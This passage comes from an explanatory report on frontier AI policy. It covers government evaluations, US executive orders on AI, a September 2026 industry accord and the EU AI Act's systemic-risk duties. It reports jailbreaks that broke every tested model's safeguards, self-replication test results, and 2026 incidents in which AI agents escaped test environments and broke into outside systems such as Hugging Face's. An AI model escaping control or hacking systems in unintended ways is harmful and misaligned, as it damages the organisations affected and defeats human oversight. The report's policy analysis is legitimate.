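so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. On CAISI's reporting scale, every 200 points triple the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek's model 800. On a task where the Chinese model has an even chance, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

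CAISI concluded that DeepSeek was about eight months behind the American frontier, whereas DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks implied about two. CAISI's figure is more believable because the centre fixed its list of tests in advance and kept some of them private. But its total weights five fields equally, and the two models were nearly level on mathematics. For someone worried about hackers, the cyber score is more useful than the total. The overall ranking is more useful to an official who wants to know who is ahead, which Lutnick's mandate also requires the centre to assess.

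GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, was a more pressing case. CAISI found it to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, which sells competing models. The usual last step is to advise the developer, but that achieves little here because Z.ai cannot recall copies people have already downloaded. Those who defend hospitals, banks and power companies can still use such a finding, and they need it quickly.

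Japan's AI Safety Institute also tested GLM-5.3 and found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Japan set up the institute in 2024 inside a public agency for information technology. The institute's guide for evaluators covers fairness, privacy and transparency as well as security. A government can evidently have an institute work on bias and still have it test models for cyberattack capabilities.

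The company Scale AI built a chemistry benchmark called DualChem with CAISI, and the government chose the subject. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 questions, such as how to synthesize a particular substance, whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were right about half the time. The best reached about 67%.

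The models' choices about which questions to answer were more worrying than their knowledge. They often identified a question as potentially harmful and answered it anyway. Researchers expected more refusals when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. Developers can respond by training models to weigh risk against benefit.

DualChem does not show how many more people could make a weapon, which is what ministers most want to know. Uplift is the usual term for the help a model gives beyond what a person could already do. The direct way to measure it is to give similar tasks to people with and without the model and compare their success. In November 2026 the American centre published draft guidance on such studies, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is open for comment until February 2027. A government agency was still drafting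 its methods three years after Bletchley, which suggests that uplift is hard to measure.

The British institute published a wider set of results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. Models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. They also gave better advice than PhD-level experts on fixing failed biology and chemistry experiments. The institute's staff searched for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that get past a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. They broke the safeguards of every system they tested, though the safeguards had improved a lot. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later.

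To assess the risk of losing control of AI, the institute tested skills that a model would need to copy itself onto other computers. In simplified environments, success rates rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. These tests don't measure how likely loss of control is, because a model that can copy itself may never do it.

### The Alignment Project

The British institute also pays for research on aligning and controlling AI systems more capable than today's. It launched the Alignment Project for this purpose in July 2025 with about £15 million, offering researchers grants of up to £1 million and access to computing power. Partners include Amazon, Anthropic and Canada's AI safety institute. The Canadian institute's mandate involves less in-house testing of new models than the British one's and more funding for outside research, part of which it distributes through CIFAR, an organisation that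 funds academics.

The government did not appeal to the far future to justify this programme, although it seems the one most likely to need such an appeal, because testers cannot measure the danger of a system that does not exist. It argued that the methods developers use to control current models would probably not be enough for more capable ones, and that the research had to come before those models because it takes time. The founding paper had made much the same point in 2023, when it warned that "our ability to develop powerful systems outpaces our ability to make them safe".

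"Future systems" in this argument means systems a few years away. Governments routinely spend money on that timescale, and on longer ones for projects such as reservoirs. It is harder to say whether the research will work. The sum is small for a state, but no evaluation shows how much any of the grants will reduce the risk, and AlgorithmWatch's objection to made-up probabilities would apply to any estimate. The danger has become easier to believe in since the launch. ABC News noted that by September 2026, reports of AI systems evading their makers' control had led President Trump to ask companies for "tremendous self-policing".

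### The people AI already harms

Critics of the British renaming thought the government was abandoning people AI is harming now. UKAuthority reported that Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, said ministers appeared to be pivoting from safety to national security. The AI Now Institute, a US research group critical of the industry, objected to the new partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory, arguing that putting frontier models into military systems creates its own security risks because the models are vulnerable to cyberattack.

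Kyle replied that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, through its work on AI assurance (checks that a system works as it should) and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funds ways to reduce discrimination by AI. It makes sense to give different problems to different teams, since a biologist who tests for weapons risks has no special skill in judging recruitment software. British equality law also still applies to employers who use biased software.

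The spending figures, however, weaken his case. The challenge opened in 2023 with about £400,000 to award, while the Associated Press's comparison implies that the institute has around $80 million a year. This gap is better evidence for the priority claim than the job advertisements AlgorithmWatch counted, because it shows the government spending far more on security risks than on the programme it named in reply to its critics. The programme's small budget need not mean neglect, since regulators with their own funds also handle discrimination. The gap also does not show that concern about the far future influenced the choice, because the security risks Kyle listed include fraud and child abuse.

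The American government gave critics no comparable answer, as Lutnick named no other office that would take over work on fairness. In March 2025 Wired had reported that NIST's new instructions to the institute's research partners removed references to AI safety and fairness and asked them to reduce "ideological bias" instead. The centre did return to one question about speech when NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* listed censorship in the Chinese company's models among the possible risks to American developers, consumers and national security.

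## US executive orders from Biden to Trump

Presidents have made most American federal policy on frontier models, mainly through executive orders, which are written instructions to executive branch agencies. The next president can cancel an order in a day. An order binds officials, but it can bind private companies only where Congress has already given the president some power over them. The authority a president claims therefore limits the duties he can impose. It also affects the reasons he gives, since a president who relies on a defence statute has to justify the order on defence grounds.

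### Order 14110

Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. He wrote that AI held both "promise and peril", and that irresponsible use could cause fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, lost jobs, weaker competition and risks to national security. He meant to protect workers, consumers, patients, students and tenants, among others.

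The strictest part of the order dealt with "dual-use foundation models". It defined these as models that were trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and were useful in many contexts. They also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health and safety. The order's examples included making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

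Biden set a temporary reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, the calculations a computer performs during training, and left the commerce secretary to devise a better one. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of computing clusters theoretically capable of at least 10^20 operations a second also had to report them. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the general threshold in about 12 days and the biological one in 17 minutes. Outside estimates of the operations used to train GPT-4, the leading model of the time, were about a fifth of the general threshold, so the rule was aimed at the next generation of models.

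Biden based the reporting requirements on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets presidents steer industry for national defence and require businesses to answer questions about what they make. Companies had to tell the government how they planned to train frontier models, how they protected them from theft, and what their safety tests had found, but they did not need permission to train or release them. Using a supply statute to ask about safety tests stretches its purpose, though less than using it to license models would have. Biden therefore justified the requirements as a way to ensure that safe and reliable AI was available for defence and critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems.

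Biden's executive order listed a model's escape from human control as a security risk, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. The order did not mention extinction, and no part of its justification depended on the far future.

### Revocation and the race for dominance

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order 14110 within hours of returning to office on 20 January 2025. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, now lists the order as defunct in its entry *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. On 23 January Trump signed order 14179, which set a new aim to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. He told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, suspend or rescind anything that obstructed the new aim, and write an action plan within 180 days.

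The harms Trump identified in Executive Order 14179 are rules that slow American companies down and AI systems with "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The order places no duties on developers, so it has no threshold for when duties apply. Its phrase "human flourishing" comes closest to the philosophers' language, but Trump gave it no time span and listed it alongside competitiveness.

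His administration published the plan, *Winning the Race* (White House, 2025), in July 2025. It opens with a statement by Trump that "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" is a national security imperative. Most of the plan is about removing regulation, building data centres and selling American technology abroad, but its passages on frontier risks are more cautious than its title suggests. It warns that the most powerful systems may pose new national security risks "in the near future", through cyberattacks and through chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It argues for testing American models on the grounds that the United States is ahead, so a danger found in one shows what foreign adversaries will soon have.

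The plan would also require institutions that receive federal research money to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and customers, so that a person who got a pathogen's recipe from a model would still struggle to obtain the material. It acknowledges that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and recommends research on control and on interpretability, the study of how models work inside. Biden had worried that a model might deceive its overseers, while the plan's main concern here is that commanders cannot rely on an unpredictable model where lives are at stake. This more immediate concern leads to much the same research.

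In December 2025 Trump criticized state AI laws in executive order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (The White House, 2025). He argued that American leadership in AI would promote "national and economic security and dominance across many domains". He objected that companies faced a patchwork of 50 regulatory regimes, which is hardest on start-ups, and that some states were forcing developers to build ideological bias into their models. His example of such bias was a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination.

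A president cannot repeal a state statute by executive order, so Trump used order 14365 to pressure state legislatures through federal officials. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states, the commerce secretary to list burdensome state laws, and agencies to consider withholding some grants, including broadband money, from states that kept those laws. He also asked for a proposed federal law that would override state laws, except those on matters such as child safety. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) still listed the resulting framework as a proposal in July.

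Trump wrote in order 14365 that he had revoked "my predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry" under order 14179. The revocation came before order 14179, and "paralyze" seems too strong a word for a requirement to file reports.

### Mythos and the shelved order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that appeared able to find security flaws in much of the world's software. If criminals find such a flaw before the software's maker repairs it, they can use it to break into any computer that runs the software. Anthropic released Mythos only to a small group of trusted partners, such as banks and large technology companies, so that they could look for flaws in their own systems before attackers had a comparable tool.

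Work on a new federal order followed the Mythos announcement and an urgent meeting about the model between senior financial officials and Wall Street executives, according to the Associated Press story *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026). At the time, Anthropic was also in a legal fight with the administration over a Pentagon contract. Trump did not name Mythos in the order, so the link between them is inferred from the timing and from the order's close resemblance to Anthropic's own arrangement, which gives restricted early access to trusted partners who defend important systems.

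Several companies had planned to send executives to a signing ceremony in the Oval Office on 21 May. Trump cancelled it because he disliked the text. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". On 2 June, he signed an order without a ceremony.

It is unclear why Trump changed his mind. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, notes that the signed text is nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May, the day after the cancelled event. If that was the version Trump had rejected, he signed almost the same policy twelve days later. O'Brien reports that some in the industry had expected the government to ask for more than 30 days with each model, so the shorter period may have been a concession made earlier.

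### Order 14409 in detail

Trump's three-page order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives its reasoning in one sentence, which states that advanced AI makes the nation stronger but also introduces "new national security considerations" that agencies need to address together. That wording is very mild given what had alarmed the banks. The order includes no figure for deaths or damage and no estimate of probability, and it surrounds the sentence with praise for deregulation.

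Nearly every task in the rest of the order concerns computer security, which makes clearer what harm it is meant to prevent. Trump told defence and homeland security officials to strengthen federal systems within 30 days, and to help critical infrastructure operators get defensive tools, including frontier models where appropriate. He named rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. These are sensible choices because they hold money or keep people alive and can rarely afford their own security teams. The order therefore mostly protects Americans who depend on such services. It also protects AI companies, since its stated policy includes guarding American intellectual property from theft by adversaries.

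The order also creates a clearinghouse for software flaws, led by the Treasury with two security agencies. Companies and infrastructure operators can join voluntarily. The clearinghouse is meant to keep participants from duplicating one another's searches, confirm that reported flaws are real, and decide which repairs should go out first. Coordination matters because a model might find thousands of flaws in a week, far more than engineers could repair.

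Section 3 gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold on it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides whether a model crosses the threshold and becomes a "covered frontier model".

Suppose a developer is training a model that is very good at breaking into industrial control software. Under the framework, the developer can ask the government whether the model is likely to qualify. The NSA tests it on the secret benchmark and finds that it does. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, which the developer and the government choose together. A water company among those partners could use the model to find and fix a security hole in its pump controls before the public, including attackers,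 can use the model.

Under the order's wording, the 30 days are a maximum and come before release to trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer. News reports often describe this slightly differently, as a month of vetting before public release. The water company has more at stake in how long it has the model before everyone else does, and the order sets no minimum for that.

Trump's trigger is clearly better than Biden's in one respect, because it tests the hacking ability that officials are worried about. Biden's trigger was an amount of computation, which is only a rough guide to danger because a developer with better methods can build a more capable model with less of it. But Biden's threshold was public, so anyone could calculate whether it applied, while a developer cannot know in advance where Trump's classified threshold lies. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access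 to new AI before anyone else* explains that developers can ask for an early ruling because a company might otherwise underestimate its own model and release it.

The order cites only the Constitution and the laws of the United States in general as its authority. This general authority is enough to direct agencies but not to compel a developer, and Trump did not invoke the Defense Production Act. Participation is voluntary, and a separate clause rules out reading the section as authority for "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" of the development, publication, release or distribution of new models. Congress could still create a licence, and a president could try to do so in another order.

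The only threat of punishment is aimed at users. Trump told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers, under existing laws on computer crime, identity fraud and wire fraud.

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the order but said that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". This is partly fair. In 2023 Biden had named automated discovery of software flaws as a reason to watch frontier models, and Trump's officials returned to that concern after a company built a model that could do it. But Biden could require companies to report on a wide range of dangers, while Trump can only ask for access to their models, although officials may learn more from that access than from a company's report.

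### Whether a voluntary scheme can work as a licence

Officials had finalised the framework by early August, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part. On the day of signing, the White House had insisted that it was not overseeing all new models, because such "government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation.

Sceptics doubted a company could really refuse. The heise article calls developers "voluntold", meaning someone else has volunteered them. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told O'Brien the order was a step in the right direction, and he was glad it was voluntary. But he considered the NSA director's discretion a "dangerous precedent", because the government could use it against companies it was quarrelling with, such as Anthropic.

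A licence is ordinarily permission without which an activity is illegal, and by that definition the order creates none. A company can release a covered model without telling anyone and still comply with the order. The case for calling it licensing depends on what would happen to a company that refused to take part. The federal government buys a great deal of software, controls exports and decides whom to investigate, so a developer might reasonably expect to be penalised for refusing. The scheme would be voluntary in practice as well as in law if a company could decline and lose nothing, but if it lost a large contract after declining, other developers would treat the 30 days as compulsory.

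Publishing the terms would help outsiders judge this, but by mid-October 2026 the administration had not done so, and the dispute remained unresolved. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. The questions he listed as still open four months after the order included which models it covered, who had seen the framework, and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters a good deal to an institute like Britain's, which depends on companies for access.

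In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the government can catch its mistakes. Liu also objects that there are no public criteria for trusted partners, so a hospital group that doesn't get early access can't tell whether it was unqualified or the officials choosing didn't know about it. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres with security clearances assess the benchmark, and that NIST publish criteria for partners. These changes would take time and money, but they would let someone other than the NSA check the tests while keeping them secret from attackers.

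### The September accord

In summer 2026, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed that models had got out of their test environments or into other organisations' systems. On 29 September, Trump signed an accord at the White House with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia, and with OpenAI's president. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects the accord's wording to those disclosures.

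The accord, which has one page of text and one of signatures, covers the harms briefly. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", and ensure that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Such unintended hacking or access had already happened at three of the signatories. Order 14409 largely omits the danger of a model breaking into a system without being told to.

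Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes the accord's aims as a positive future "for the American people and the world" and "a safe future for everyone". These are the broadest descriptions of the people protected in any of Trump's AI policies and, like Bletchley's "for the good of all", they don't mention distant generations. The accord applies to training and deploying frontier models, a term it does not define.

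The duty consists of four layers of checks. A company runs internal controls on its models, and a separate internal team makes sure the controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls independently, and a committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure problems are fixed. Banks use similar layers to control financial risk. The checks rely heavily on the outside auditor, but the company chooses that auditor, and the accord does not require anyone to publish the findings.

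Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it. The signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility". Basu also notes that Anthropic's leaked investor prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Securities law gave the company a reason to disclose the worst risks in the prospectus. The accord it signed does not use the word "existential".

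### "Super intelligence" as an official term

On the same day, Trump signed order 14434, which tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In the order, the new term means whatever federal law already defines as AI, according to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, including email spam filters. The order therefore doesn't adopt the idea of superintelligence found in the cosmic-stakes literature, where the word usually means an intellect far beyond any human's.

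The reasons for the name change concerned AI's image rather than its possible effects on humanity, in the near or far future. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reports that Trump told the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, and that the White House objected in a fact sheet to the suggestion that AI merely copies human thinking. Trump also polled his followers on social media, and 65% of respondents preferred the new name to "superior intelligence".

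The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days, ending on 28 November, to propose a definition for Congress that could make the word more specific. If the definition described systems that surpass people across most fields, federal law would for the first time single out the kind of machine the philosophers worry about. Even then, Congress would not necessarily be legislating for the far future, since such a machine could harm people soon after someone built it.

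In early December, some agencies were still writing "AI". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes Trump on 4 December defending "superintelligence" as the more accurate term. He added that the technology might sometimes be "too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

### What national security leaves out

National security is a strong reason for a government to give because protecting the public from attack is among the least disputed functions of a state, and Republicans and Democrats both accept it. It also doesn't depend on a theory about future people. But a comparison of the documents shows that it covers only some harms.

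| Harm | Order 14110 (2023) | Action plan (2025) | Order 14409 (2026) | Accord (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Named | Named | The only ability the benchmark tests | Named |
| Chemical or biological weapons | Named | Named | Absent | Named |
| Models escaping human control | Named | Research on control, chiefly for reliability | Absent | Unintended hacking |
| Discrimination | Named, with tasks for agencies | An instruction to cut references to diversity from federal guidance | Absent | Absent |
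| Lost jobs | Named, with tasks for agencies | Retraining for displaced workers | Absent | Absent |

Even as a national security measure, order 14409 has large gaps. A model that could guide an amateur through making a nerve agent, but was mediocre at hacking, would not be a covered frontier model. CAISI could still test it under its agreements with developers, but the 30-day arrangement would not apply. The instruction to prosecutors has a similar gap, because it is aimed at people who use AI to break into computers. When a model breaks into a company's network during a test that its developer set up badly, there may be no such person to charge.

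A national security justification also leaves out harms that involve no adversary, such as a landlord's screening software wrongly rejecting tenants, however many people they affect. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (CBCF, 2026), an entry in the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's tracker of executive orders, summarises order 14409 as covering innovation, work with the private sector, cyber defence and intellectual property. People outside the United States also receive little attention, although American companies sell their models worldwide.

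This narrowing does not support the account of its cause given by critics who make the priority claim, although they could cite it. Biden's order covered discrimination and jobs as well as weapons and loss of control. On the same day, Trump discarded both the work on discrimination and the binding duty to report on catastrophic risks. His stated reasons were pursuing dominance and opposing "ideological bias", neither of which comes from concern about the far future.

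The same reason can also justify opposite policies. Trump cited national security in January 2025 for removing checks on frontier models and in June 2026 for adding one. The argument that slower companies would lose to China nearly stopped the second order. To decide how much delay to accept for a given reduction in risk, a president would need estimates of both, and none of these orders contains either estimate.

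## Systemic risk in the EU AI Act

The European Union can legislate only where a treaty gives it power, and no treaty gives it a general power to protect the public. The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, therefore based the AI Act of 2024 on Articles 16 and 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, according to the law's opening lines (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *EU AI ACT & UK AI Principles Navigator*). Article 16 covers personal data. Article 114, the main basis for the rules on frontier models, allows the EU to replace differing national rules that obstruct trade between its members. The EU could not have relied on national security, as American presidents did, because its treaties leave national security to the member states.

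If Germany required developers to test their models for hacking ability, Italy required them to buy insurance and France required neither, a company offering one model across Europe would have to follow several sets of rules. This gives the EU a reason to write a single set. Trade alone does not determine how strict those rules should be, but Article 114 also directs the Commission, the EU's executive, to start from a high level of protection when it proposes market rules on health, safety, the environment or consumers.

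The aims in Article 1 of the Act fit this legal basis. Legislators wanted to improve the single market, encourage the use of trustworthy AI and support innovation, while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights from AI's harmful effects "in the Union". That phrase makes the protected group narrower than Bletchley's "all". A blackout in Brazil would fall outside the aim of protection unless its effects reached Europe. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, is based on Article 114 alone.

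### The definition, the trigger and the duties

Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely along the value chain, which includes the companies that build products on a model.

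A regulator can foresee that a model with strong hacking skills might help criminals shut down a port next year. The definition leaves little room for longtermist calculations because they depend on numbers nobody can foresee in this way, such as the population in the year 50,000. Harm to "society as a whole" could include human extinction, but it could also include a collapse of the payment system.

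Article 51 determines which models the rules cover. The main test is whether a model's capabilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models, in the words of Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*. This is nearly Bletchley's definition of frontier AI without the word "today's", so the standard rises as models improve. Taken literally, it covers only the very best models. In practice, the presumption that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such capabilities matters more. This threshold is a tenth of the general one in Biden's order.

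A developer can try to show that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for example because very many businesses use it. Legislators wrote in *Recital 111* that the threshold should change as algorithms and hardware improve, and that benchmarks should supplement it.

Under Article 55, developers of these models must test them, including with adversarial attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware against theft and hacking. Developers do not need a licence, but the Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Biden's order required only reporting, whereas the EU also requires developers to reduce the risk.

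### How large a disaster legislators had in mind

The European Commission's *Recital 110* gives the fullest account of what legislators feared from frontier models. It lists major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, serious consequences for public health and safety, harm to democratic processes and to public and economic security, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. A recital explains a law's purpose and helps courts interpret it, but creates no duties itself.

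Legislators attributed a second list of risks to "international approaches". It covers weapons, hacking, interference with critical infrastructure, disinformation, bias against individuals or communities, and models that copy themselves or train other models. It also includes "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase that almost certainly comes from the Bletchley Declaration, which uses the same words. The phrase committed governments to almost nothing when they agreed on it in 2023, but it now guides the interpretation of a law with large fines.

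The last item describes a chain reaction that could harm, at most, "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". "An entire domain activity" probably means a whole sector, such as banking or air travel. A "community" might be a village or, at a stretch, a nation. The largest clear example is a city. If a city of two million lost its clean water, the result would be terrible, and preventing it would justify a good deal of testing, but it would be far less severe than the death of eight billion people. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, quoted a warning about extinction in a speech while legislators were still negotiating the Act, but they did not mention extinction in this recital.

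Both lists are open-ended, so a court could also count a larger disaster as a systemic risk. But the duties can be justified without appealing to such a disaster, so the dependence claim fails here, as it did for Bletchley.

### How a developer decides that a risk is acceptable

Article 55 requires developers to reduce systemic risks but does not specify how. Independent experts appointed by the Commission set out a procedure in the safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Developers can sign the code or show that they comply with the Act in another way, but signing is not conclusive proof of compliance.

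Signatories have to consider four named risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, where someone uses a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but may conclude that a particular model has none. This gives some support to the priority claim. Recital 110 lists discrimination alongside weapons, but a signatory can decide that discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model and drop it from the rest of the assessment, which it cannot do with weapons.

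For each risk, the developer writes scenarios, tests the model, and estimates how probable and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a word such as "moderate", or a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros. The developer also defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one the model has not reached, and explains how it will use them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. It then adds a safety margin, because testing may not have revealed everything the model can do and users may bypass the safeguards. The developer may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

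The code's weak point is that each company sets its own limit for acceptable risk. The company has to justify that limit to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and normally has to involve outside evaluators, so it cannot pick a convenient limit in private. But two companies could defend different limits for the same danger, and the code gives no common figure for a tolerable chance of disaster. AlgorithmWatch's objection to probabilities with no track record applies here too. A verbal rating avoids false precision but is harder to check.

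Signatories also recognise the precautionary principle, particularly for risks that scientists still lack the data to assess fully, and agree to consider the current pace of research. This is nearly the opposite of Lutnick's instruction that CAISI concentrate on "demonstrable" risks.

An appendix to the chapter lists harm that is difficult or impossible to reverse among the features that can contribute to a systemic risk. Developers must report a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure within two days, compared with five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. An attack that destroyed the large transformers in a power grid might qualify, since replacing them can take many months. None of the chapter's ten commitments mentions extinction or human survival.

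### A model with strong hacking skills

Suppose a company plans to train a model with 3 × 10^25 operations. The model will cross the threshold, so the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing this, possibly while training is under way. The company could argue that the model poses no systemic risk, but early tests show it is unusually good at finding software flaws.

Within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release, the company has to settle its safety framework. It defines three tiers of hacking ability: basic (exploiting flaws that are already public), advanced (finding new flaws in widely used software) and autonomous (breaking into a well-defended network without human help). It decides not to release a model in the autonomous tier without much stronger safeguards than it has now.

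Next, its analysts work through a scenario in which criminals use the model to shut down a group of hospitals. They estimate a 2% to 5% chance of such an attack in the first year and damage of €200 million to €1 billion if it happens, so the expected damage is between €4 million and €50 million. The top figure is more than twelve times the bottom one, which shows how much the estimate depends on judgement. Neither figure includes harm to people not yet born.

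Testers then run the model with its safeguards off, and it completes most but not all stages of a simulated break-in. That puts it in the advanced tier. The company applies its safety margin and treats the model as autonomous, because a user with better tools might get it through the remaining stages. The company cannot release the model yet, so it trains the model to refuse requests for attacks, blocks suspicious accounts, improves its protection against theft and initially limits access to vetted security firms. When it repeats the assessment, the estimated chance of a hospital attack falls below 0.5%, which is acceptable under its framework.

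A company normally sends the AI Office a report by launch day with the model's test results and the reasons for releasing it. If someone later uses the model in a serious cyberattack, the company has five days from learning of the model's involvement to send a first report on the incident.

The result looks much like early access under Trump's order 14409, except that in Europe the company runs the test itself and the Commission can fine it for testing badly.

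### The first enforcement cases

The duties took effect in August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on 2 August 2026, when it already had an obvious first case.

On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, recount that OpenAI took responsibility five days later. The attacker was a combination of agents built on two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, which had behaved unexpectedly during an internal evaluation. An Anthropic model also got into the systems of three outside organisations during testing.

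Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations panel of 40 experts, argued that the Hugging Face breach had brought together three long-predicted conditions for loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also rejects treating uncertainty about that outcome as evidence that the systems will stay controllable.

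The Commission first used its powers in the last week of August, when it asked some developers of the most advanced models about their security, the access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that one concern was that people or an AI could steal a model. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright that week, so its inquiries were not limited to catastrophic risk.

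OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the summer's incidents. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The office asked the companies to report every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026). The Commission now uses the term "loss-of-control incidents" for events that have already happened.

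As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January.

### Tests that escape the laboratory

Virkkunen said in October that Europe's existing rules were adequate to deal with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Some lawyers doubt that the rules apply to incidents involving such agents, because the Act exempts research.

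The Act's text gives the companies a good argument. The definition of a general-purpose model, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 111* quotes, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 2 also exempts research and testing before release. An unreleased model that escapes during an internal test therefore seems to fall outside the Act, however much damage it does.

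Several points favour the Commission. Article 55 covers systemic risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use, and signatories of the code agree to manage risk during development, before release. The exemption would not protect GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI had already put it on the European market. Article 2 also excludes testing "in real world conditions" from the exemption, although that phrase fits a planned trial better than an accident. According to Stanciuc, the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

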